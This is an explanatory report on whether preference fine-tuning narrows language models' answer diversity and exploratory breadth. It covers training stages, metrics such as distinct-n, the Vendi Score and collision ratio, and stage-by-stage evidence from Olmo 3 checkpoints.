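# Does preference fine-tuning cost language models exploratory breadth that they need?

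## How language models are trained and what breadth means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then train it on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better, until it behaves like an assistant. Training on those judgments is called preference fine-tuning. It tends to make a model's answers more useful and reliable, but it often makes them more alike. Some of the lost variety is unwanted, such as the many ways of getting a sum wrong, but a model may need some of it to find an unusual solution or represent an unusual view.

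### The training sequence

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to estimate, at each point, how likely every possible token is to come next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer. The model therefore implicitly assigns a probability to every possible answer, although there are too many to list.

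A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues documents more than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, federal funds for faith-based organizations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

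The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same loss function as before but usually counting only the answer tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples by Lambert's account. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. SFT teaches by imitation, so a model can learn to copy good summaries without anyone stating what makes a summary good, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out. SFT alone can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each prompt has a single target answer, the model that minimizes the loss puts all the probability on that answer.

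Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons instead. A judge looks at two or more answers to the same prompt and records which is better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model altered to output a single score instead of text. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the judgments:

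$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of zero predicts an even split among judges, and a gap of 2 predicts that 88% of them prefer A. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. In the second step, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

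The preferences used in fine-tuning often don't come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute. In 125,000 of the pairs, the chosen answer is simply the one from a large model (Qwen3-32B), and the rejected answer is the one from a small model (Qwen3-0.6B). GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. If Olmo 3 loses variety at this stage, the taste of human raters may have little to do with it.

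In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the outcome and sets the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, describes typical checks as whether the math answer matched or the code passed its tests. The training loop resembles that of RLHF, but RLVR is not a form of preference fine-tuning because it doesn't use judgments about which outputs are better or worse.

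Developers freely depart from the textbook order above. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, as going through SFT, then a long stretch of RLVR, then SFT again, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and preference scores together. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Comparing a released model with its base therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between, and much of the evidence on narrowing comes from such comparisons.

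### Temperature, entropy and the KL penalty

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at default settings, to name a random city in the world. The vast majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without the user's chat history. Someone who asked once would notice no problem, because Valparaíso is an acceptable answer. But thousands of cities would be acceptable, and almost all the probability was concentrated on one. Researchers call this mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one or a few of many acceptable answers. The example does not show what caused it, because the test included only the finished model and no earlier stage of its training.

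An obvious remedy is to sample more randomly, usually by raising the temperature. The sampling software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that each city is one token and the model gives Valparaíso 90% and Nairobi 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. At temperature 1 the ratio stays at 9 to 1. At temperature 2 it falls to 3 to 1, at 0.5 it rises to 81 to 1, and near zero the software picks Valparaíso almost every time. Temperature flattens or sharpens the whole distribution without changing the ranking, so raising it can also make nonsense more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the probability released by a higher temperature went to invalid tokens instead of rare valid ones.

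Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is $H = -\sum p \ln p$, summed over the possible answers, but it is easier to understand as $e^H$, the effective number of answers. Ten equally likely cities have an effective number of 10. If Valparaíso takes 90% and the other nine share the remainder equally, the effective number drops to about 1.7, even though all ten cities remain possible. High entropy is not good in itself, since a model that printed random characters would also have high entropy.

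RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each answer that the model being trained produces, developers take the answer's log probability under that model and subtract its log probability under the reference model. The average of these differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers multiply it by a coefficient, β, and subtract the product from the reward.

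In the ten-city example, if the reference model gives every city equal probability and the model in training moves to 90% Valparaíso, the divergence is about 1.76. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course lecture, cites 0.05 as the β in one current open-source training library. At that setting, the penalty for the collapse is less than 0.1 points of reward, which a modest preference for Valparaíso in the reward model could offset. The meaning of β varies between papers, which can mislead readers. In Lambert's notation, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, but Dierking and colleagues put β in the denominator, so a larger β lets the model move further away.

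### Four meanings of breadth

Exploratory breadth is the range of answers, methods and hypotheses that a model will try. No single test measures all of it. Studies that report a loss of breadth usually measure one of four properties, and a model can lose one while keeping another.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. GPT-5.5 lacked it on the city question. The right amount depends on the task. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covering many valid answers, as in brainstorming, from matching a particular distribution, as in simulating a population's opinions. A simulated fair coin that lands heads 95% of the time covers both outcomes but doesn't match the distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than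 the human or other target text they should resemble, so narrowing has to be tested for in each case.

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers to which it attaches 60% confidence, about 60% should be correct. A model could give the same answer to a question every time, attach 60% to it, and be perfectly calibrated with no diversity at all. Another could give ten different answers and attach 95% to each. (Banayeeanzade and colleagues use "calibration" for something else, namely how a model distributes probability among valid and invalid tokens.)

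Steerability is the ability to adopt a stated perspective when instructed to. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products by default but should switch to vegan ones when it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default does little harm if the model switches when it should. When they trained models toward one side of cultural-value questions, the models became more one-sided by default and harder to steer to the other side. They then trained the models only to recognize which answer expressed which view. This restored much of the steerability but left the one-sided default mostly in place, which is good evidence that steerability and default one-sidedness are separate properties.

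Sorensen and colleagues also found that models can lose steerability while largely keeping their general abilities. They compared released instruction-tuned models with their base models on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt, such as predicting one person's survey answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. On general capability tests, it fell in only 2 of 24, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the loss. The instruction-tuned models had been through several kinds of training, however, so the result does not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

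The remaining property, exploration while solving a task, concerns what a model does with an environment it can act in. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting the complete solution to a task where an agent (a model that issues commands and reads the results) would come across it. In 97.54% of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores, the open model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation of a command that returns the solution, but it called the command in only 0.53% of runs. Such runs might differ in wording, order of steps and even final answers, and so score well on output diversity, while nearly all of them fail to use the most useful fact available.

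Exploration also depends on many things besides training. When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high without changing its weights, it went from using the planted solutions in 11% of runs on a set of terminal tasks to using them in 37%. In a separate test on software tasks, giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool raised their success rate but made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Weak exploration in a deployed agent is therefore poor evidence by itself that preference fine-tuning damaged the model. Weak exploration is fairly common. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on three interactive tasks with a limited number of moves and found that they explored too little, often doing significantly worse than simple hand-written rules.

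### The explore–exploit tradeoff

Those hand-written rules address an old problem in decision-making, the explore–exploit tradeoff. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, illustrate it with a person who has moved to a new city and found a favorite restaurant. The person can exploit what already works by going back, or explore by trying somewhere new, which risks a worse dinner tonight but may turn up a better favorite. No single rule settles this choice for every environment. Exploration can be random, where the person occasionally picks a place that looks worse, or directed, where the person favors the places they know least about. Sampling at a higher temperature resembles random exploration, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cautions that it does not systematically produce deep exploration.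 In *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, the psychologist Gopnik describes the danger of exploring too little as getting stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would make them better. The usual advice is to explore early and narrow later, and Gopnik has argued that childhood does this for humans.

### Three claims to judge

Carried over to language models, the advice suggests that preference fine-tuning might narrow a model too early or too hard. For that worry to justify a change in training, three claims must all hold:

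1. Preference fine-tuning narrows the model, over and above what other training stages do.
2. The model needs some of what it loses, for solving problems, for serving people with different views, or for learning new tasks later.
3. A different order of training, or a different objective, would keep the needed part at an acceptable cost in quality and reliability.

Evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the next. A drop in output diversity after DPO is evidence of narrowing, but if all the lost answers were wrong, the model is better off without them. Even if a model is shown to have lost something useful, it may be that no known training method would have prevented the loss. A method that preserves variety by leaving the model less reliable may suit a tool that proposes hypotheses but not a medical assistant.

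Evidence from RLVR needs its own label throughout this report because it bears only indirectly on the claim about preference fine-tuning. The reward comes from a different source, and Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes for reasoning use no KL penalty to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. The effects on diversity can also differ. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much sampled answers differed in meaning at successive stages of Olmo 3's training. Models that went straight from the base model to RLVR kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. In the line of models first trained on example answers with step-by-step reasoning, SFT removed 62% of that diversity and DPO a further 4%. Comparing only that line's final model with its base could easily have led someone to blame preference fine-tuning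 or RLVR for a loss that came almost entirely from SFT.

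## Measuring the variety of a model's answers

The Olmo 3 percentages above measure how much the answers differed in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues also scored the same answers for variety of wording. On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the finished reasoning model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who scored only the wording would have concluded that training made the stories more varied. Prompts, sampling settings and quality checks can mislead an evaluator just as badly.

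### Collecting the answers

The evaluator first chooses prompts and sorts them by kind of task, because variety that helps in one task may be a fault in another. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 prompts in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing (a riddle) and opinions (the best car to get in 2023). They added 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, using GPT-4o to pick out those that allow several good answers. An evaluator testing a particular model should add tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, and report each category separately.

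The evaluator then draws $K$ answers to each prompt, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer influences another. Zhang and colleagues drew 10, and Karouzos and colleagues drew 16. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the evaluator has to decide whether to measure the reasoning or the answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and measured only the final answers.

An evaluator can use the same temperature for every model, use each model's recommended temperature, or sweep over a range. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, although the recommended setting for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature shows the effect of changes in the model's weights, but the results may differ from what users see at the recommended settings. A sweep takes more computation but lets the evaluator compare models at equal quality. Other sampling choices also affect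 measured variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measured the share of distinct word pairs in an OLMo model's text. The share was 0.57 with sampling from the full distribution, 0.53 with nucleus sampling (which drops the least likely tokens) and 0.32 when the model always produced its most likely token.

The evaluator then scores each answer's quality, using a program where possible and a human or model judge otherwise, before scoring diversity. Keeping the failed answers is useful because including or excluding them can reverse the result of a diversity comparison.

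### The measures

**Distinct-n** is the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) divided by the total number. "Try the soup" and "Try the stew" contain four word pairs, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Two recommendations of the same restaurant in different words would score high, though they offer the user only one option. Long texts also reuse words, which lowers the score. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is meant to correct for length:

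$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{N\left(1 - \left(\frac{N-1}{N}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ the total and $N$ the number of possible ones. The denominator is the expected number of different n-grams in $T$ random draws. The correction is small for short answers. With $N$ = 100,000 and $T$ = 5,000, the denominator is about 4,877. EAD figures from different papers are hard to compare because researchers set $N$ differently. Karouzos and colleagues use the model's vocabulary size, while *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses the vocabulary size to the power $n$, which leaves almost no correction for word pairs or longer n-grams.

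**Embedding distance** is a measure of meaning. A neural network turns each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The embedding-based diversity score is 0 when all the embeddings coincide and near 1 when the answers are unrelated. It doesn't measure quality, so gibberish can score very high. Two answers can also have similar embeddings when they share a topic but disagree about it.

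**Contradiction between answers** is measured with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication in both directions, then subtract the average from one. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and anything higher means that they conflict. Because these classifiers were trained on single sentences, the researchers paired the sentences of longer answers in order. When the Olmo 3 reasoning model scored above 1 on contested topics, they could not tell whether it was expressing several viewpoints or being inconsistent.

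**The Vendi Score**, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is the effective number of different answers. The evaluator fills a $K \times K$ table with the similarity of every pair, divides it by $K$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for an effective number, with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. If any two answers are either identical or unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of answers in each group of identical answers, so two equal groups give a score of 2. The score ranges from 1 to $K$, so 16 samples can show at most 16 kinds of answer. It also measures variety only as well as the similarity function measures how alike two answers are. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that differ in how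 much weight they give rare answers.

**Collision probability** is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If answer $y$ has probability $p(y)$, then

$$C = \sum_y p(y)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{target}}}$$

Ten equally likely answers give $C$ = 0.1, so the effective number of answers, $1/C$, is 10. Long texts almost never match exactly, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also defines $C$ as the average similarity between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The collision ratio $R$ compares the model with a target, such as the people it should represent. $R$ is 1 when the two are equally varied, above 1 when the model is too narrow and below 1 when it is too spread out. $R$ compares only the amount of variety, so a model could have an $R$ of 1 while giving none of the answers that people give.

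**Validity and diversity**, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues define them, are a pair of scores. Let $V$ be the set of valid answers and $\tilde p$ the model's distribution over them once the invalid answers are gone:

$$\text{validity} = \sum_{y \in V} p(y), \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

Suppose a question has ten valid answers, and the model puts 80% of its probability on valid ones, split evenly among four of them. Its validity is 0.8 and its diversity is 0.4. Both numbers are needed, because a model that gave a valid answer only 1% of the time could still have a diversity of 1. The definition treats all valid answers as equally good and requires knowing how many there are, which is possible for African capitals but not for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes a measure that needs no extra human labels and scores how well a set of answers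 covers the valid possibilities.

**NoveltyBench** uses a practical definition of sameness. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. Standard text-similarity scores agreed poorly with human judgments of this, so Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,000 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on them. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 further pairs (71% according to the paper's appendix), so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark's distinct score is the number of groups among $k$ answers. Its utility score also includes quality:

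$$\text{utility} = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + w_2 n_2 u_2 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, $n_i$ is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat, and $p$ is the chance that the user asks for another answer. Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8, so a new second answer counts 80% as much as the first, and a new third answer counts 64% as much. They tested 20 models, most of them from 2024. The small Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers, an average of 6.7 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o. But its utility was only 2.8, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o, because many of the extra answers were poor.

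### A worked example

Suppose a preference-tuned model and its base model each answer a prompt eight times. The tuned model's answers fall into groups of 5, 2 and 1 matching answers. Eight answers make 28 pairs. The group of five contains 10 matching pairs and the group of two contains 1, so 11 of the 28 match. The base model's answers fall into groups of 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so only 2 pairs match. With the base model as the target, the collision ratio is 11/2, or 5.5.

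Suppose someone reads the answers and finds that all eight from the tuned model are usable, but both of the base model's repeated answers are nonsense. That leaves the base model with four usable answers, all different.

| | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of answer | 3 | 6 |
| Matching pairs | 11 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Vendi Score, if answers are identical or unrelated | 2.5 | 5.7 |
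| Kinds of usable answer | 3 | 4 |
| Pairs with two different usable answers | 17 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

When only usable answers count, the base model leads by four kinds of answer to three, instead of six to three. Someone who asks only twice is more likely to get two different usable answers from the tuned model (61% of the time) than from the base model (21%). The tuned model still repeats its usable answers more often, with 39% of pairs matching, compared with none for the base model.

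### Counting only usable answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in real models. They adapted 108 programming-contest problems by keeping the description of the input and removing the task, so that a program could do anything sensible with, say, a list of four numbers. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test input. The researchers could therefore judge both validity and meaning without a language model. They had no such test for stories, so for 100 story prompts they used GPT-4.1 mini to score the quality of the stories and the similarity of pairs.

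They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, matching models by family, size and prompt. The table gives their effect sizes, which are differences measured in standard deviations; 0.8 is conventionally considered large. A plus sign means the second model in the row is more diverse.

| Comparison | Programs, ignoring quality | Programs, counting quality | Stories, ignoring quality | Stories, counting quality |
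|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | +1.29 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| SFT to preference-tuned | −1.86 | +0.77 | −2.39 | +1.54 |
| SFT to DPO only | −1.52 | +0.39 | −1.61 | +0.96 |

Every comparison changes sign when the measure of variety includes quality. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models (an effect of −1.31), but they still came out ahead overall because they produced so many more valid programs.

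This is consistent with the studies that find a loss of diversity. Raw measures describe how much a model's answers differ, regardless of quality. Shypula and colleagues measured how much usable variety a fixed number of answers contains, which can increase even when the model repeats itself more. Which measure matters depends on the use. A person who reads three suggestions needs most of them to be good. A programmer with an automatic test can easily discard bad answers, so they can draw hundreds more and benefit from a base model's wider range. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, is relevant in that second case.

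The result is imperfect evidence about preference fine-tuning. SFT alone raised usable variety over the base model about as much as preference tuning did, so the comparisons that start from SFT are more informative. The "preference-tuned" group also includes Tülu 3 models whose last stage was RLVR. In the cleanest comparison, SFT to DPO, the gain was statistically significant for stories but not for programs (p = 0.27).

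The scoring formulas also favor quality heavily. For stories, the score for a pair is the quality of one story times the quality of the other times how much the two differ. If the quality of both stories doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the score would rise from 0.14 to 0.19 even if the difference fell from 0.9 to 0.3. For programs, the paper gives two conflicting versions of the pair score. The main text counts a valid program paired with a broken one as different, but the appendix scores that pair zero. In the worked example, the base model leads by 22 pairs to 17 under the main-text version, while the tuned model leads by 17 to 6 under the appendix version. An evaluator should report the share of usable answers, the diversity among them and the number of different usable answers per $K$ draws.

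### Chat templates, length and sample size

Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with a template, a set of special markers that show where each turn begins, and the software adds the same markers to every user's prompt. Base models usually get plain text, so a difference in variety between the two kinds of model can come from the format rather than the training. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave the same instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Across five models and nine tasks, the plain prompt produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average embedding distance between completions of a short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, they asked for a random news headline 1,024 times. Nearly all the headlines were about science when they used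 the template, while the plain prompt also produced headlines about sports, health and politics.

The dialogue layout mattered more than the particular markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless strings, or with just the words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety. Raising the temperature increased variety much less with the template than without it.

However, plain prompts can also make answers less accurate. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template. It solved 39% of a set of school math problems with the template and 24% without it, so some of the added variety may have consisted of worse answers. But a second copy, which they fine-tuned and tested on plain text, solved 44% and still wrote more varied stories than the templated model (0.53 against 0.42). The template itself therefore seems to narrow answers. A fair comparison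 with the base model would test the tuned model in both formats and score the quality of its answers in each.

Differences in answer length can also distort the comparison. Preference-tuned models tend to write longer answers, and *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that n-gram scores fall with length even when the content stays varied. The tuned model can then look narrower than it is. One possible fix is to cut every answer to the same length, but the score depends on where the cut falls. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) scored the designs of 73 websites with a version of the Vendi Score and got 12.0 from full pages but 16.3 from only the tops of the pages. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reduced the length problem during training by penalizing stories shorter than a comparison model's average, on the grounds that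 scores from model judges could not be reliably corrected afterwards. For a finished model, the simplest approach is to request a set length and check that the answers comply. However, this hides variety in length, which is useful because some users want short answers and others want long ones.

Sample size matters most for scores that divide by it. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one such score, the number of groups of answers divided by the number of samples. A model that can give only five kinds of answer would score up to 0.5 on 10 samples but no more than 0.05 on 100. Shypula and colleagues show that for any model with a limited repertoire, this kind of score falls toward zero as the number of samples grows, whereas the share of pairs that differ settles at a fixed value. Pair-based scores are also safer when an evaluator discards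 bad answers, because the models then have different numbers of answers left.

Small samples are also noisy. In the worked example, a third matching pair from the base model would cut the collision ratio from 5.5 to 3.7, so a conclusion should rest on many prompts. Even with 73 websites, the 95% interval around the score of 12.0 ran from 9.1 to 15.0. The usual bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement, creates duplicates, which make diversity look too low. Resampling whole prompts, with each prompt's answers intact, avoids this.

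### Compared with whom?

A base model is a convenient reference, but its answers do not necessarily have the right amount of variety. Suppose eight people answered the prompt in the worked example and 6 of their 28 pairs of answers matched. Compared with these people, the tuned model would be too narrow, with a collision ratio of 1.8, and the base model would be too varied, with a ratio of 0.33. Training that made the base model somewhat narrower would therefore bring it closer to people.

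Human baselines are rare and usually small. For NoveltyBench, eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts themselves. Their answers were more varied than those of most models, though probably less varied than the public's would be, since all eight worked or studied at one institution. Zhang and colleagues then asked three leading models to keep giving different answers, with the earlier answers in view, and the models roughly matched the human group's variety. Those models could still produce the alternatives but rarely did so by default.

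The right human comparison also depends on the model's role. One person asked eight times for the best car will probably name the same car each time, while eight people will name several. It is fair to compare a model that acts as one consistent adviser with the single person, and one that simulates survey respondents with the group.

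## Which training stages narrow the answers

Much of the belief that preference fine-tuning narrows models comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared RLHF models with models trained only through SFT. In summarization, RLHF reduced variety on several measures of wording and meaning, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Repeated summaries of one text became more alike, and so did summaries of different texts. In instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference.

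Later papers, such as *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cite this result as evidence that alignment training can reduce diversity. Comparing RLHF models with SFT models is a fair way to measure RLHF's effect, but it misses any diversity SFT had already removed. Measuring each stage's share of the loss requires a copy of the model from the end of every stage. The Allen Institute released such copies, called checkpoints, for Olmo 3.

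### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The tasks included summaries, programs, math problems, stories and questions on contested topics. For each prompt they drew 16 answers. The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that share one base model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million worked examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed.
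- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to RLVR.

The table shows how much diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, measured by embedding distance. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

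| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines ended with nearly the same diversity of answers. By the Vendi Score, the base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 different answers in 16 attempts, and the finished models gave about 1.8. Sampling settings explain little of this gap, which would have been slightly larger if the base model had used its recommended settings.

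The developers trained the models in the Instruct row from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, and Instruct SFT raised this to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT can evidently widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the broader mix of data sources was responsible, though retraining an already narrow model may have effects of its own. None of the 13 checkpoints went through Instruct SFT directly from the base model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Instruct data would have narrowed the base model's answers.

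The averages also combine very different results across tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced diversity by 63 points on predicting a program's output, but by only 2 points on requests from real users. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO raised diversity by 21 points and RLVR then lowered it by 37.

The loss of diversity sometimes came with a large gain in quality, so diversity scores alone are not enough to tell whether the trade was good. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, DPO reduced diversity by 53 points but raised the share of the Instruct model's summaries that a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred to the reference summaries from 20% to 95%. On Reddit posts, DPO reduced diversity by 19 points, and the share fell from 72% to 70%.

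The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is less impressive given that most of them had barely improved on the base model and still behaved much like it. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On a test of following precise instructions, they averaged 49%, compared with 45% for the base model and 79% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as it would if nothing had changed.

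One RL-Zero model is an exception. After a longer run of training on code, it solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, while the base model solved less than a fifth. Its programs were slightly more diverse overall than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but the ones that worked were less diverse (0.07 against 0.12).

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

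A model that stops making a dozen different mistakes will look less varied, and nobody should mind. To separate this effect from a real loss, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity twice, once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones alone ($D_c$). Where the fall in $D_a$ also appears in $D_c$, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers. The rest of the fall comes from removing errors:

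$$\text{share that is real narrowing} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

The share of the loss that was real narrowing varied widely by task. It was 83% for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for math and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the paper's text gives 38%, but applying the formula to its table of average scores gives about 65%. Between the base model and the finished Think model, diversity fell from 0.291 to 0.089 over all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 over correct ones. A separate comparison of program structure also points to substantial narrowing on MBPP, where the average structural difference between two correct programs fell from 0.93 to 0.59.

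The HumanEval figure is weak evidence for a different reason. $D_c$ requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its score therefore comes from a few problems, probably easy ones, while the tuned model's score covers nearly the whole set. The same mismatch affects the other tasks less severely.

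These comparisons are between the base model and the finished one, so they don't show which stage narrowed the correct answers. The next table uses results from the paper's appendix to compare the Instruct line just before and just after DPO.

| Task | Accuracy, before and after DPO | Diversity of correct answers, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 73% → 77% | 0.098 → 0.137 |
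| Algebra | 56% → 51% | 0.110 → 0.067 |
| Geometry | 26% → 23% | 0.140 → 0.082 |
| Precise instructions | 79% → 79% | 0.171 → 0.155 |
| Python (HumanEval) | 63% → 73% | 0.109 → 0.095 |
| Python (MBPP) | 32% → 33% | 0.098 → 0.059 |

On algebra, geometry and MBPP, DPO cut the diversity of correct answers by about 40% while accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, so removing errors can't explain the loss. This is the best evidence from Olmo 3 that preference fine-tuning itself removes acceptable variety. The value of that variety is less clear. Correct solutions to an algebra problem share a final answer, so the embedding score reflects differences in the model's explanations. Some of these are differences in method and others only in presentation.

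### Majority voting and written reasoning

One practical use of variety is majority voting, in which a program samples many answers to a problem and keeps the most common one. Voting helps when a model's wrong answers vary but its correct answers agree. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80% for the base model, by 22 to 26 points for the RL-Zero models, and by 0.4 points for the finished Think model.

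Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to the Think model's near-identical answers, but high accuracy also limits the gain, since a model that is right 93% of the time can improve by at most 7 points. The narrower model was still the better choice for these problems, because a single answer from Think was more accurate than the base model's majority vote.

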